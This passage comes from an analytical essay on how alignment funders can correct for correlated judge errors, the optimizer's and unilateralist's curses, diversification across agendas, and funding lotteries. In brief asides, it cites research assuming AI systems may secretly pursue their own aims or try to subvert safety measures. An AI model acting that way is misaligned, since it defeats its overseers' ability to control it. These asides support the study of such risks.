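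### Shared error looks like real difference

A funder that knew ρ could use n* in place of n when it shrinks its estimates. It can't work out ρ from the ratings, however. Let judge j's rating of agenda i be

μᵢ + gᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μᵢ is the true value, gᵢ is the error that all the judges make about this agenda, and eᵢⱼ is judge j's own error. Across agendas, these have variances τ², γ² and v, and none is related to the others.

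The funder can estimate v from how much judges disagree about the same agenda, and τ² + γ² + v/n from the variance of the agendas' average ratings. Subtracting v/n leaves τ² + γ², but the funder cannot tell how much of that sum is real differences (τ²) and how much is shared error (γ²), because a perceptive panel and a prejudiced one could produce identical ratings.

Empirical Bayes, which takes the prior from the ratings themselves, treats the whole sum as τ². It therefore keeps too much of each estimate's distance from the mean. The correct share is smaller by a factor of

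τ²/(τ² + γ²).

If shared error makes up half of the apparent variance, the funder should halve every corrected distance. Here is what that would do to three importance ratings from the 2025 survey, assuming that single ratings of the same sub-area have a variance of 1:

| Sub-area | Published | Corrected for independent noise | Also corrected for shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.11 |
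| Forecasting which abilities will emerge | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| Loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 3.04 | 3.43 |

The order stays the same, but oversight and forecasting would no longer pass a minimum standard of 4.2.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose a funder compares ten agendas using a panel so large that independent errors average out, and the agendas' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's rating is on average 1.54 above the mean. If half the variance is shared error, the winner's true quality is on average only 0.77 above the mean. Empirical Bayes would not shrink the 1.54, because the independent errors have already averaged out and the method cannot detect shared ones.

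The ratings do set an upper limit on shared error. In the survey, the corresponding estimate of τ² + γ² was 0.25. Even if all of that were shared error, the correlation between two raters' errors would be 0.25/(1 + 0.25), or 0.2. If single ratings have a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the limit is about 0.4. Judges who disagree a lot about each agenda can't have nearly identical errors, but even a modest correlation becomes the main problem in a large panel.

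The correction can change the ranking when the panel's shared error is larger for some agendas than for others. Suppose again that a typical agenda would avert 100 micro-dooms and that τ is 30. A large panel estimates 160 for a fashionable agenda and 140 for an obscure one. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 45 for the fashionable agenda and 15 for the obscure one, the corrected values are 118 and 132, so the obscure agenda ranks higher.

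Fashion might raise estimates consistently instead of making them less reliable. In that case, the funder should subtract the average overestimate before shrinking the estimates. Both corrections require some evidence that people misjudge popular agendas more than unpopular ones. Popularity alone isn't enough evidence, because good agendas also attract people.

### What alignment researchers have in common

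In 2024, AE Studio, a marketing and software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited nearly all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong. Most were under 30, and about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

The researchers rated interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) as the most promising directions. Next came methods for making current kinds of AI systems behave better, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theory. They accurately predicted how the community would rate the same directions. Yet they generally thought existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly and were not on track to solve alignment.

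Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. If so, researchers are making the same mistake about which agendas are promising. But quick, measurable progress could also be a good reason to favour an agenda, since it lets people find mistakes early. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches, as the survey's write-up acknowledges, so it has an interest in concluding that the popular ones are overrated.

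The accurate predictions are also weak evidence of deference. Researchers must know the prevailing opinion to defer to it, but knowing it doesn't mean that they deferred. On other questions, they misjudged their colleagues' views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) within five years, but they thought that most of their peers did.

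In the 2025 survey of research priorities, three kinds of evaluation ranked in the top five. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, ranked far lower, and raters disagreed about it. They would have agreed more if they were simply repeating the field's opinion. The comparison is only partial because the two surveys asked different questions.

The 125 people in AE Studio's sample would count as about nine independent judges if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, and as about three if the correlation were 0.3.

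### Why agreement alone proves little

People who judge accurately also agree with each other, because their judgements follow the same facts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. With that figure in the formula, the 13 people would count as only 1.6 independent judges, but the correlation that belongs in the formula is the one between their errors. If the forecasts moved together only because real sales rose and fell, the errors could be independent, in which case the 13 people would count as 13.

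The same caution applies to the higher correlations the paper lists for other fields, such as 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When judges agree, a funder may gain little from adding another, because either their average is already accurate or they share a mistake that another judge like them will probably make too.

Evidence about where opinions come from is more useful. Experts' opinions usually correlate because they see the same data, have similar training and discuss their views openly, and all three apply to alignment. Respondents to AE Studio's survey included participants in the same training programmes, such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, and nearly all respondents came through one forum. A handful of funders also pay for much of the field. A funder that asks its grantees which agendas look promising may just get its own opinion back, because it chose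 many of them for working on agendas it liked. These conditions make shared errors likely, but they don't show how large the errors are.

Broomell and Budescu built a model in which each judge gives personal weights to several pieces of evidence, or cues, and combines them with some random error. In this model, the correlation between judges depends heavily on the correlation between cues. Suppose one judge rates agendas only by their publications and another only by how many researchers they attract. If those two measures have a correlation of 0.8 and neither judge makes random errors, the judges' ratings also have a correlation of 0.8, even though they share no evidence. If both measures reflect fashion, two methods that seem independent will favour the same overrated agenda.

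Deference can make judgements correlated even when the original evidence was not. *A potential problem with group epistemics* gives the example of Alice, who studies whether artificial general intelligence will arrive within 20 years and becomes more confident that it will. Bob reads mostly the same sources and reaches a similar view. He then notices Alice's opinion, treats it as further evidence and becomes more confident than the sources or Alice's reasoning can justify.

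The double counting grows as more people join. Suppose each person has one new piece of evidence and treats the beliefs of everyone before them as independent. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, and the fourth counts it four times. If that evidence was misleading, many people may end up confidently wrong about the agenda.

Deferring can still make sense for an individual. A new researcher choosing a job may do better by trusting experienced colleagues than by relying on their own weak judgement. But the funder already has those colleagues' ratings, so a rating that repeats them adds no information. The funder should ask the new researcher for two ratings, one based only on evidence they have examined themselves and one that also takes account of other people's opinions, and use the first in its average.

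### AI models as judges

Researchers can measure shared error directly in AI models by giving them questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not have raised that number above 2.6.

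A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have all been wrong together.

Using models from different companies did little to make their judgements more independent. Kohli found the three highest correlations between models from different families, and choosing the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier and much larger comparison, found that a shared developer or architecture made models agree more often when both were wrong. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models.

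Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. These are their results for 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
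| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weak models to the panel lowered the average correlation between errors, but the three strong models were still more accurate without them. On a second set of questions, about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage, and the panel of eleven had the most accurate majority vote, at 71.3%. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces noise, so it isn't enough on its own to identify the best panel.

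A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

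Shared training does not explain all of this agreement, since some mistakes are tempting to almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should compare agreement on a wrong answer with how strongly that answer attracts other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that a flawed question could explain why models from different companies make the same confident error, although the paper's sample was small. An agenda with an appealing but faulty argument could likewise mislead judges who have nothing in common.

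These tests used questions with agreed answers. There is no agreed answer to how promising an alignment agenda is, so the correlations might be higher or lower when models rate agendas. But a funder that asks five leading models to rate an agenda and gets five similar numbers should not treat them as five independent opinions.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Shared error can enter even earlier, through the research that judges base their ratings on. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. They argue that the agents' results may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents would have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and similar training and data.

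Their example is a set of ten papers, each suggesting that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they give much less assurance than ten independent results. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers all depend on a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and they are all wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 5%.

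Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes to be harder to find, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Human reviewers also share biases, so the problem is not limited to AI. The paper is an argument about future research programmes and does not measure the correlations. Its argument gives funders a reason not to rate an agenda more highly just because AI agents have produced a hundred papers on it. They should find out how many of the papers would fail if one assumption were false.

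### Making judgements more independent

The easiest remedy is to have judges write down their ratings before they talk. Suppose four judges have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, so the noise in their average is 0.5s. If the other three each move halfway towards the first speaker's rating, the noise rises to 0.66s, and the average is only as accurate as that of 2.3 independent judges. The ratings also end up closer together, so a funder that estimated the noise from the remaining disagreement would get 0.25s, less than half the true figure.

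Discussion can also help, because a colleague can correct a judge who has misread a proposal. But in the TASTE study, it did not improve agreement with judges outside the conversation. A funder could keep the ratings from before and after discussion, accepting changes made because a judge learned a fact or noticed a misreading and ignoring those that only follow someone else's opinion. Writing down ratings before discussion does not correct errors the judges already had.

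Judges from different backgrounds can reduce those errors, even if they know less. Suppose a funder averages the judgements of two insiders whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The average has an error variance of 0.80. Adding a third such insider lowers this to 0.73, while adding an outsider with twice the error variance but no correlation with the insiders lowers it to 0.58. The outsider is the better choice unless their error variance is more than 3.4 times an insider's. Broomell and Budescu cite similar work by Hogarth from 1978, which found that a judge who lowers the panel's average correlation can improve a panel more than a more accurate judge.

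The tests on AI models support this only in part. Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent, and adding much weaker judges helped on one set of questions but not on the other. For alignment, a statistician or a security engineer who has worked outside the field might be a better addition than a fourth person from the same training programme. The judgements of someone with no technical background would probably be too noisy.

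Asking judges for their reasons helps a funder find errors with a common source. If six judges favour an agenda and five of them cite the same experiment, the funder can check that experiment, or ask those five judges how they would rate the agenda if the result failed to replicate. Asking for reasons might also make judges' errors more correlated. When Kohli had the AI models reason step by step before answering, the average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. People may respond differently, but a funder loses little by collecting ratings before asking for reasons.

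A more ambitious approach estimates each judge's accuracy and how the judges' errors correlate, then gives less weight to judges who err together. This needs a record of past errors, which alignment funders mostly lack. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that simple averages often perform well when data are scarce, because estimating skill and correlation adds errors. It proposes a compromise between simple averages and estimated weights. Kohli found that even when the answers were known, weights based on correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

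The average correlation between judges can also mislead, because it can hide a group that tends to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in one test so that a particular group of models was wrong together more often. The correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. A funder should therefore check whether one group of judges, such as former colleagues, is responsible for an agenda's high rating.

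The funder can ask how much remaining shared error would change its decision. In the survey example, oversight of AI agents had an importance rating of 4.41 after the ordinary correction, against an average of 3.82. It would still pass a standard of 4.2 if shared error made up less than about 35% of the apparent variance. Advisers may be able to agree on whether that share is above or below a third even if they can't estimate it precisely.

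### When any one funder can approve a project

Independent judgements can cause trouble when each judge can act alone. A project needs only one funder, so it goes ahead if any funder likes it, including one that has badly overestimated its value. If the project is harmful, having more independent funders makes it more likely that one will fund it by mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

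Suppose funders each make an unbiased estimate of a harmful project's value and approve the project if their estimate is positive. The project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in these estimates. A single funder would approve it 16% of the time. If the funders' errors are independent, at least one of five would approve it 58% of the time, and at least one of ten would approve it 82% of the time.

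Correlated errors reduce this particular danger. If the five funders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the project goes ahead falls to 41%, and if they always make the same error, it returns to 16%. The funders can do much better by keeping their judgements independent and deciding together. With independent errors, the project would go ahead about 3% of the time if it required three votes out of five, and about 1% of the time if the funders averaged their estimates.

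The danger is smaller for projects that can only waste money, since the funder that misjudged the project bears most of the loss. In alignment, projects are more dangerous if they could make AI systems more capable without making them safer, or publish a method that helps people misuse them. Researchers disagree about when such risks are acceptable. In AE Studio's survey, they generally rejected the view that people should avoid all alignment research that might also advance AI capabilities.

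Requiring joint approval for every project would create the opposite problem. If each of five funders could veto a project whose true value was one standard deviation above zero, at least one would block it 58% of the time. Funders could limit joint decisions to projects with a serious risk of harm, and exchange written estimates before discussing them.

A funder considering such a project should also find out whether others have turned it down. If four funders examined it and rejected it as harmful, a fifth that wants to fund it has probably overestimated its value. If the four had no staff to read the application, or don't fund that kind of work, their refusals are almost no evidence about its value. If three of them rejected it only because the first did, the four refusals amount to a single independent judgement.

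## Dividing money and researchers among agendas

The optimizer's curse alone does not justify splitting money among several agendas, even though the agenda with the highest initial estimate is the one a funder has most likely overrated. Once the funder has corrected its estimates, it should give everything to the agenda with the highest corrected estimate if each dollar given to an agenda does as much good as the last and the funder cares only about the expected amount of good it does.

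In an earlier example, an established agenda had a corrected value of 140 micro-dooms and a speculative one had 118. If each figure is for spending the whole budget on that agenda, giving everything to the established agenda averts 140 on average, while an equal split averts 129. The correction already accounts for the chance that the funder is wrong about which agenda is better.

Splitting money among agendas does reduce disappointment. In the earlier example of three agendas worth −1, 0 and 1, a funder that backs the agenda with the highest raw estimate expects 1.22 on average and gets 0.68. A funder that gives each agenda a third of its money expects zero on average and gets zero, so its forecasts are right on average, but it forgoes any gain from choosing.

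### Diminishing returns

The best reason to diversify is that an agenda's fiftieth million dollars usually does less good than its first. Suppose spending x dollars on an agenda does a√x units of good, where a is higher for better agendas. Four times the money then does twice the good, and one more dollar adds a/(2√x). The funder should move money to wherever the next dollar adds most, until it adds the same everywhere. At that point √x is proportional to a, so each agenda's share of the budget is proportional to a².

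If the raw estimates of a are 3, 2 and 1, the shares are proportional to their squares, 9, 4 and 1, which gives 64%, 29% and 7%. If the funder should move each estimate halfway to the mean to correct for the curse, the estimates become 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the shares become 50%, 32% and 18%. The correction therefore makes the best division more even when returns diminish.

Funding all three agendas matters more than the exact shares. If the corrected values are right, the best division produces 3.54√B units of good, where B is the budget in dollars. Dividing by the raw estimates produces 3.47√B, and equal thirds produce 3.46√B. Giving everything to the top agenda produces 2.5√B, 29% less than the best division.

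How fast returns diminish matters much more:

| Good done by ten times the money | Shares from raw estimates | Shares from corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 57%, 32%, 12% | 45%, 33%, 22% |
| 3.2 times as much (the √x case) | 64%, 29%, 7% | 50%, 32%, 18% |
| 7.9 times as much | 98%, 2%, 0% | 90%, 10%, 1% |
| 10 times as much | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

These shares describe all the money an agenda receives, including money from other funders. Suppose others have already given the three agendas $60 million, $25 million and $5 million, and a new funder has $10 million. With the corrected values and √x returns, it should give nothing to the agenda it rates highest, $0.6 million to the second and $9.4 million to the one it rates lowest. A donor with $100,000 should give it all to the third. (If the other funders neglected the third agenda because they knew something,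 the new funder should lower its estimate first.)

### Small grants as a way to learn

A funder that expects to make more grants later can pay for information now. In a simplified version of the earlier example, with agendas worth 140 and 118 and no diminishing returns, the funder spends a tenth of its budget on the speculative agenda, learns exactly how good it is, and gives the rest to whichever agenda then looks better.

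Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how the speculative agenda's true value is distributed around the corrected estimate of 118. The standard deviation after the correction is about 27. If the distribution is normal, the trial raises the average result only from 140 to 140.6, because the agenda is seldom good enough to change the decision.

Now suppose that 118 is the average of a 10% chance of 1,180 and a 90% chance of nothing. The tenth of the money spent on the trial averts 11.8 on average. The remaining money averts 0.9 × (0.1 × 1,180 + 0.9 × 140), or about 220, for a total of about 231. The corrected value is the same in both cases, but only the second agenda is clearly worth a trial. Shrinkage estimates an agenda's average value, but a trial is valuable because the agenda might be far better than average.

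Real trials are unreliable. If a good agenda passes the trial 70% of the time and a worthless one 20%, an agenda that passes has only a 28% chance of being good and is worth 330 on average. A funder that took success as proof would expect 1,180, so the curse also applies at the second stage. The trial still raises the average total to 181. But if waiting for the result reduces the usefulness of the remaining money by more than about a quarter, the funder is better off skipping the trial. This loss is a serious concern for anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years.

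Statisticians study such choices as bandit problems, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best by playing them. One well-known method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's estimated payoff and picks the machine with the highest total. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the established agenda scores 167 and the speculative one 172, so the speculative one gets the next grant. The funder should add the bonus to the corrected estimate, because adding it to the raw one would reward the same noise twice. The bonus also makes sense only while the funder has later grants that the results could improve.

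The gambling analogy is imperfect because a gambler sees each payout, while a funder never observes how promising an agenda is. A small grant may show that a technique works on a small model, or that a team is competent, without showing whether the agenda lowers the risk of catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined two machines whose payouts stay hidden, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The gambler can look up the first machine's model number, but the second has no markings. The lookup will most likely show that the first machine is worthless, in which case the gambler should prefer the second, which still has a 10% chance. Similarly, an agenda can rank first because nobody has found a way to test it. A funder that ranks it first is not making a mistake, but the funder should pay for a test if anyone can devise one.

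### Risk and ambiguity

Investors diversify to avoid ruin. If two agendas would each avert 100 micro-dooms on average, with a standard deviation of 60 and independent results, splitting the money equally reduces the standard deviation of the total to 42. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both agendas fail if AI advances quickly, the standard deviation falls only to 52.

It is unclear why a funder should accept a lower average for that reduction in variance. A micro-doom is already a change in the probability of catastrophe, so a funder that wants to minimize that probability should care only about the average number averted. Some of what people call risk aversion is a wish for more than one chance of success, which a risk-neutral funder shares. Suppose each of two agendas has a 30% chance of preventing a disaster with full funding and a 20% chance with half. If their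 chances are independent, half-funding both gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If they always succeed or fail together, half-funding both gives only a 20% chance, and the funder should fully fund one instead.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as not knowing which prior to trust. The earlier example compared an established agenda with an estimate of 10 and a speculative one with an estimate of 1,000. The better choice depended on τ, the spread of agendas' true values in powers of ten. If τ is 0.4, the corrected means are 5.9 for the established agenda and 3.7 for the speculative one. If τ is 0.7, they are 8.9 and 23. A funder that wants the best worst-case outcome gives everything to the established agenda. One that wants to minimise its largest possible loss from trusting the wrong prior gives 87% to the speculative agenda. Dislike of ambiguity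 can therefore lead to very different divisions, including one with no diversification.

### Disagreement about basic assumptions

Some disagreements are more fundamental than a difference in priors. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Its main example compares malaria nets, which save a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns that free more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a human's, and no good if hens' suffering doesn't matter.

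Karnofsky favoured diversifying across worldviews at his own organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, because he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly similar in expected value and each had a limited supply of excellent projects. He roughly estimated that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would do only twice as much good. He had also considered the argument against diversifying. If one worldview's projects look 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right would justify giving it everything, and a philanthropist doesn't need to diversify to avoid anything like bankruptcy.

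His example has ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it does 5 under the best one. Dividing the budget equally gives 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving it all to the best worldview only doubles that worldview's 5 units to 10. If returns diminish smoothly at that rate, the total is highest, at 15.7, when the best worldview gets about 53% of the money and the others get about 5% each.

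Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, commenting on titotal's essay, said that the optimizer's curse was a problem for his organisation too, and one of many reasons he found worldview diversification attractive. The example shows how the curse could favour diversification. Suppose the best worldview looks 20 times as good as the others. Concentrating then yields 40, against 29 for an equal division. If correcting for the curse halves that lead on a logarithmic scale, the worldview is really about 4.5 times as good, and the equal division yields more, 13.5 against 9. Without diminishing returns, the funder would still do best to give that worldview all the money.

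Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Worldview Diversification*, relies more on moral philosophy. It argues that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. The organisation therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard. The four worldviews it uses concern global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals.

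That argument is weaker within alignment, where the basic disagreements are mostly about facts. The research firm Arb Research listed the assumptions behind each agenda in its 2025 "shallow review" of technical AI safety. For example, adjusting models' behaviour through further training assumes that deception is hard for AI systems. AI control researchers assume that systems are already trying to subvert safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work from them anyway. People can put probabilities on such claims and compare the agendas on one scale. Suppose a funder thinks the first assumption has a 70% chance of holding and the second a 30% chance, and that each agenda is equally useful if its assumption is right and useless otherwise. With √x returns, the best funding shares are proportional to 0.7² and 0.3², or 84% and 16%.

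Funders also have practical reasons to concentrate on a few agendas. Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident in one cause. He found that a cause benefits greatly from one full-time specialist, supported by one to three colleagues who know enough to give informed feedback. A funder with two grantmakers can't staff ten agendas this way, and its estimates of all ten would be noisier than its estimates of two. Some agendas need a minimum amount of money or people before they achieve anything, and small grants to several of those could all be wasted.

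A funder that works in several areas can change direction faster if its views change, because it already has staff who know those areas. This advantage matters little to a small donor, who can give to a different organisation next year.

### Researchers choosing for themselves

Most researchers choose their own agendas. Suppose three agendas have values of 3, 2 and 1, and each of 100 researchers joins the one that looks best to them, judging each value with an independent error of standard deviation 1. About 73 join the best agenda, 22 the second and 5 the third. If the good an agenda does also grows with the square root of its number of researchers, this is almost the ideal division of 64, 29 and 7, and it achieves over 99% of the greatest possible good.

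More accurate researchers would produce less as a group. If their errors were half as large, 92 would join the best agenda and total output would fall by about 8%. If they made no errors, all 100 would join it and output would fall by about 20%. Shared errors reduce output the most. If all 100 have the same error of standard deviation 1, they all join the same agenda, which is the wrong one 27% of the time, and average output is 28% lower than with independent errors.

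*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) examined this conflict between what is reasonable for one scientist and what is good for science. Kitcher imagined that the evidence favored one theory of combustion over another by 51% to 49% until an experiment reversed the figures, and every rational chemist changed sides. With the evidence so close, it would have been better if some chemists had kept working on the earlier theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists kept working on continental drift although physical arguments seemed to rule it out, and Kitcher thought geology was better off for it.

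In his model, N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods, only one of which can work. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. The overall chance of success is greatest when the number using the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

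With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the chance of success is highest, at 89%, when about 53 use the first method and 47 the second. If all 100 use the first method, which is more likely to work, the chance is 60%.

Ambition can bring the chemists close to this division. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, a crowded method becomes less attractive. When extra people quickly raise a method's chance of success, the share of chemists using the first method settles near p₁/(p₁ + p₂). That is about 67 of the 100 chemists, and the chance of success is still about 89%.

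The mechanism can fail if a method needs many people before it makes progress. A single chemist who leaves the popular method achieves almost nothing, so nobody leaves. This is more likely in larger communities. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads could solve this by moving their whole group at once. A funder of alignment research could do the same by hiring five people together to start a neglected agenda.

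*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. It argues that this priority rule divides resources efficiently when later successes add little to the first. Alignment may not meet that condition, since a second method that worked for different reasons would be a valuable backup if the first failed. The priority rule would then draw too few researchers to the second method.

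The results of both models are sensitive to their assumptions. The philosopher Michael Weisberg notes on a project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the models. In simulations with weaker assumptions, such as scientists who don't know what everyone else is working on, they found that the results could change and even reverse.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2010 simulations tested how communication affects the way researchers divide themselves between two methods, with success rates of 50% and 49.9%. In each round, researchers tried whichever method they thought better 1,000 times, then saw their own results and those of their contacts. Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on the worse method more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. With full communication, a run of bad luck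 could make everyone drop the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have shown it was better. Very stubborn researchers avoided this problem, but if they also saw few results, the group often failed to agree at all.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a widely read study of more than 1,000 biopsies found no bacteria in the stomach, partly because it used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, but two Australians later showed that they do and won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Researchers who later analysed the ulcer literature dispute that too much communication was to blame. Others found that many results of models like Zollman's depend on the chosen settings, but that the benefit of temporary diversity appears in many of them. A funder could get that benefit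 without restricting communication by paying a few people to continue with an agenda after one discouraging result, until somebody has repeated the test.

### Where the people and money are now

In its 2025 review, Arb Research put more than 500 full-time staff on iterative alignment, its name for adjusting a model's outputs through further training. The other figures in this selection come from the review's data table:

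| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, another branch of interpretability | 50–100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
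| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 |

These estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly captured published work. Another 2025 estimate put all of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff, so the totals depend heavily on whether they include the teams that train commercial models.

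If returns follow the square root, a split of 500 people to 3 is right only if *a* is about 13 times as large for iterative alignment as for the learning-theoretic agenda. But nobody chose that split by comparing how promising the two agendas are. AI companies employ most of the people working on iterative alignment, and would probably do much of it anyway because it makes their products more useful. A philanthropic funder should treat those 500 people as given and ask where its own money would add most.

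A newer count, which used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, found 2,328 on AI safety. Four areas made up 73% of them: interpretability (28%), alignment training (20%), adversarial robustness, and red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses). There were 27 papers on agent foundations and nine on AI control. Much work in the smaller areas appears in reports and blog posts instead, so the real imbalance is probably less extreme.

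Philanthropic money comes from fewer funders than the variety of agendas suggests. Coefficient Giving, under its present or former name, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of those papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. It supports very different agendas, but if its staff misjudge one, few other philanthropists can make up for the mistake. However, 804 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available had no link to a known safety organisation or funder.

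### Lotteries for proposals that are nearly tied

A funder can divide money among agendas in different amounts, but it can't usefully hire a fraction of a researcher. Some science funders use lotteries to choose among individual projects near the funding cutoff. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund have used lotteries, mostly for unconventional research, and the Swiss National Science Foundation introduced one for its junior researcher fellowships.

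Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed a way to decide which proposals should enter. Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's severity and random error. It shrinks the quality estimates and then calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is

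1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that the other one is at least as good.

For example, the earlier correction of the 2025 survey gave oversight of AI agents a 57% chance of being more important than forecasting which abilities will emerge. If the list contained only those two, the formula would give them expected ranks of 1.43 and 1.57. Ordinary ranks of 1 and 2 would hide how close they are.

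The funder then draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. For each proposal, the model gives a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose range includes the line enter the lottery, those whose whole range is above it get money, and those whose whole range is below it don't. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% a political choice, made to keep the lottery small. A 95% range would have put many more proposals in the lottery.

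The method was tested on real scores from the February 2020 fellowship call. After an initial sorting had removed the strongest and weakest applications, five panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. Differences between proposals accounted for between 31% and 50% of the variance in single scores. The panels had 14 to 29 members, so their average scores were much more reliable than single scores. If differences between proposals account for 33% of the variance in single scores, they account for 87% of the variance in the average of 14 independent judges' scores. With three judges, they account for only 60%, so an alignment funder with three raters per proposal would have wider ranges and would send more proposals into the lottery.

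A lottery can't have a higher expected value than choosing the agenda with the highest corrected estimate, but it loses very little when the estimates are nearly tied. Oversight's corrected importance rating was only 0.08 points above forecasting's, so tossing a coin between them would lose 0.04 points on average. The funder would save the hours its staff would have spent arguing over a difference they can't detect. In a Finnish comparison that Heyard and colleagues cite, two panels that discussed the same proposals agreed with each other no more closely than the averages of the outside reviewers' scores had.

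A lottery may also reduce the effect of reviewers' tendency to mark down risky proposals and work that crosses disciplines. But a biased reviewer can still keep a proposal out of the lottery, and a mistake shared by all the assessors makes the calculated ranges too narrow. The winners' raw scores will still tend to be too high, so the funder should base its expectations on the corrected values. Two proposals can have the same corrected value even if only one carries a real chance of serious harm, so the funder should assess such risks separately before the draw.

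## Checking chosen projects against what was expected

A funder that has corrected its estimates and divided its money still doesn't know whether the corrections were the right size. To find out, it has to write down what it expects from each project before deciding which to fund, and later compare those expectations with the results.

### Recording a forecast

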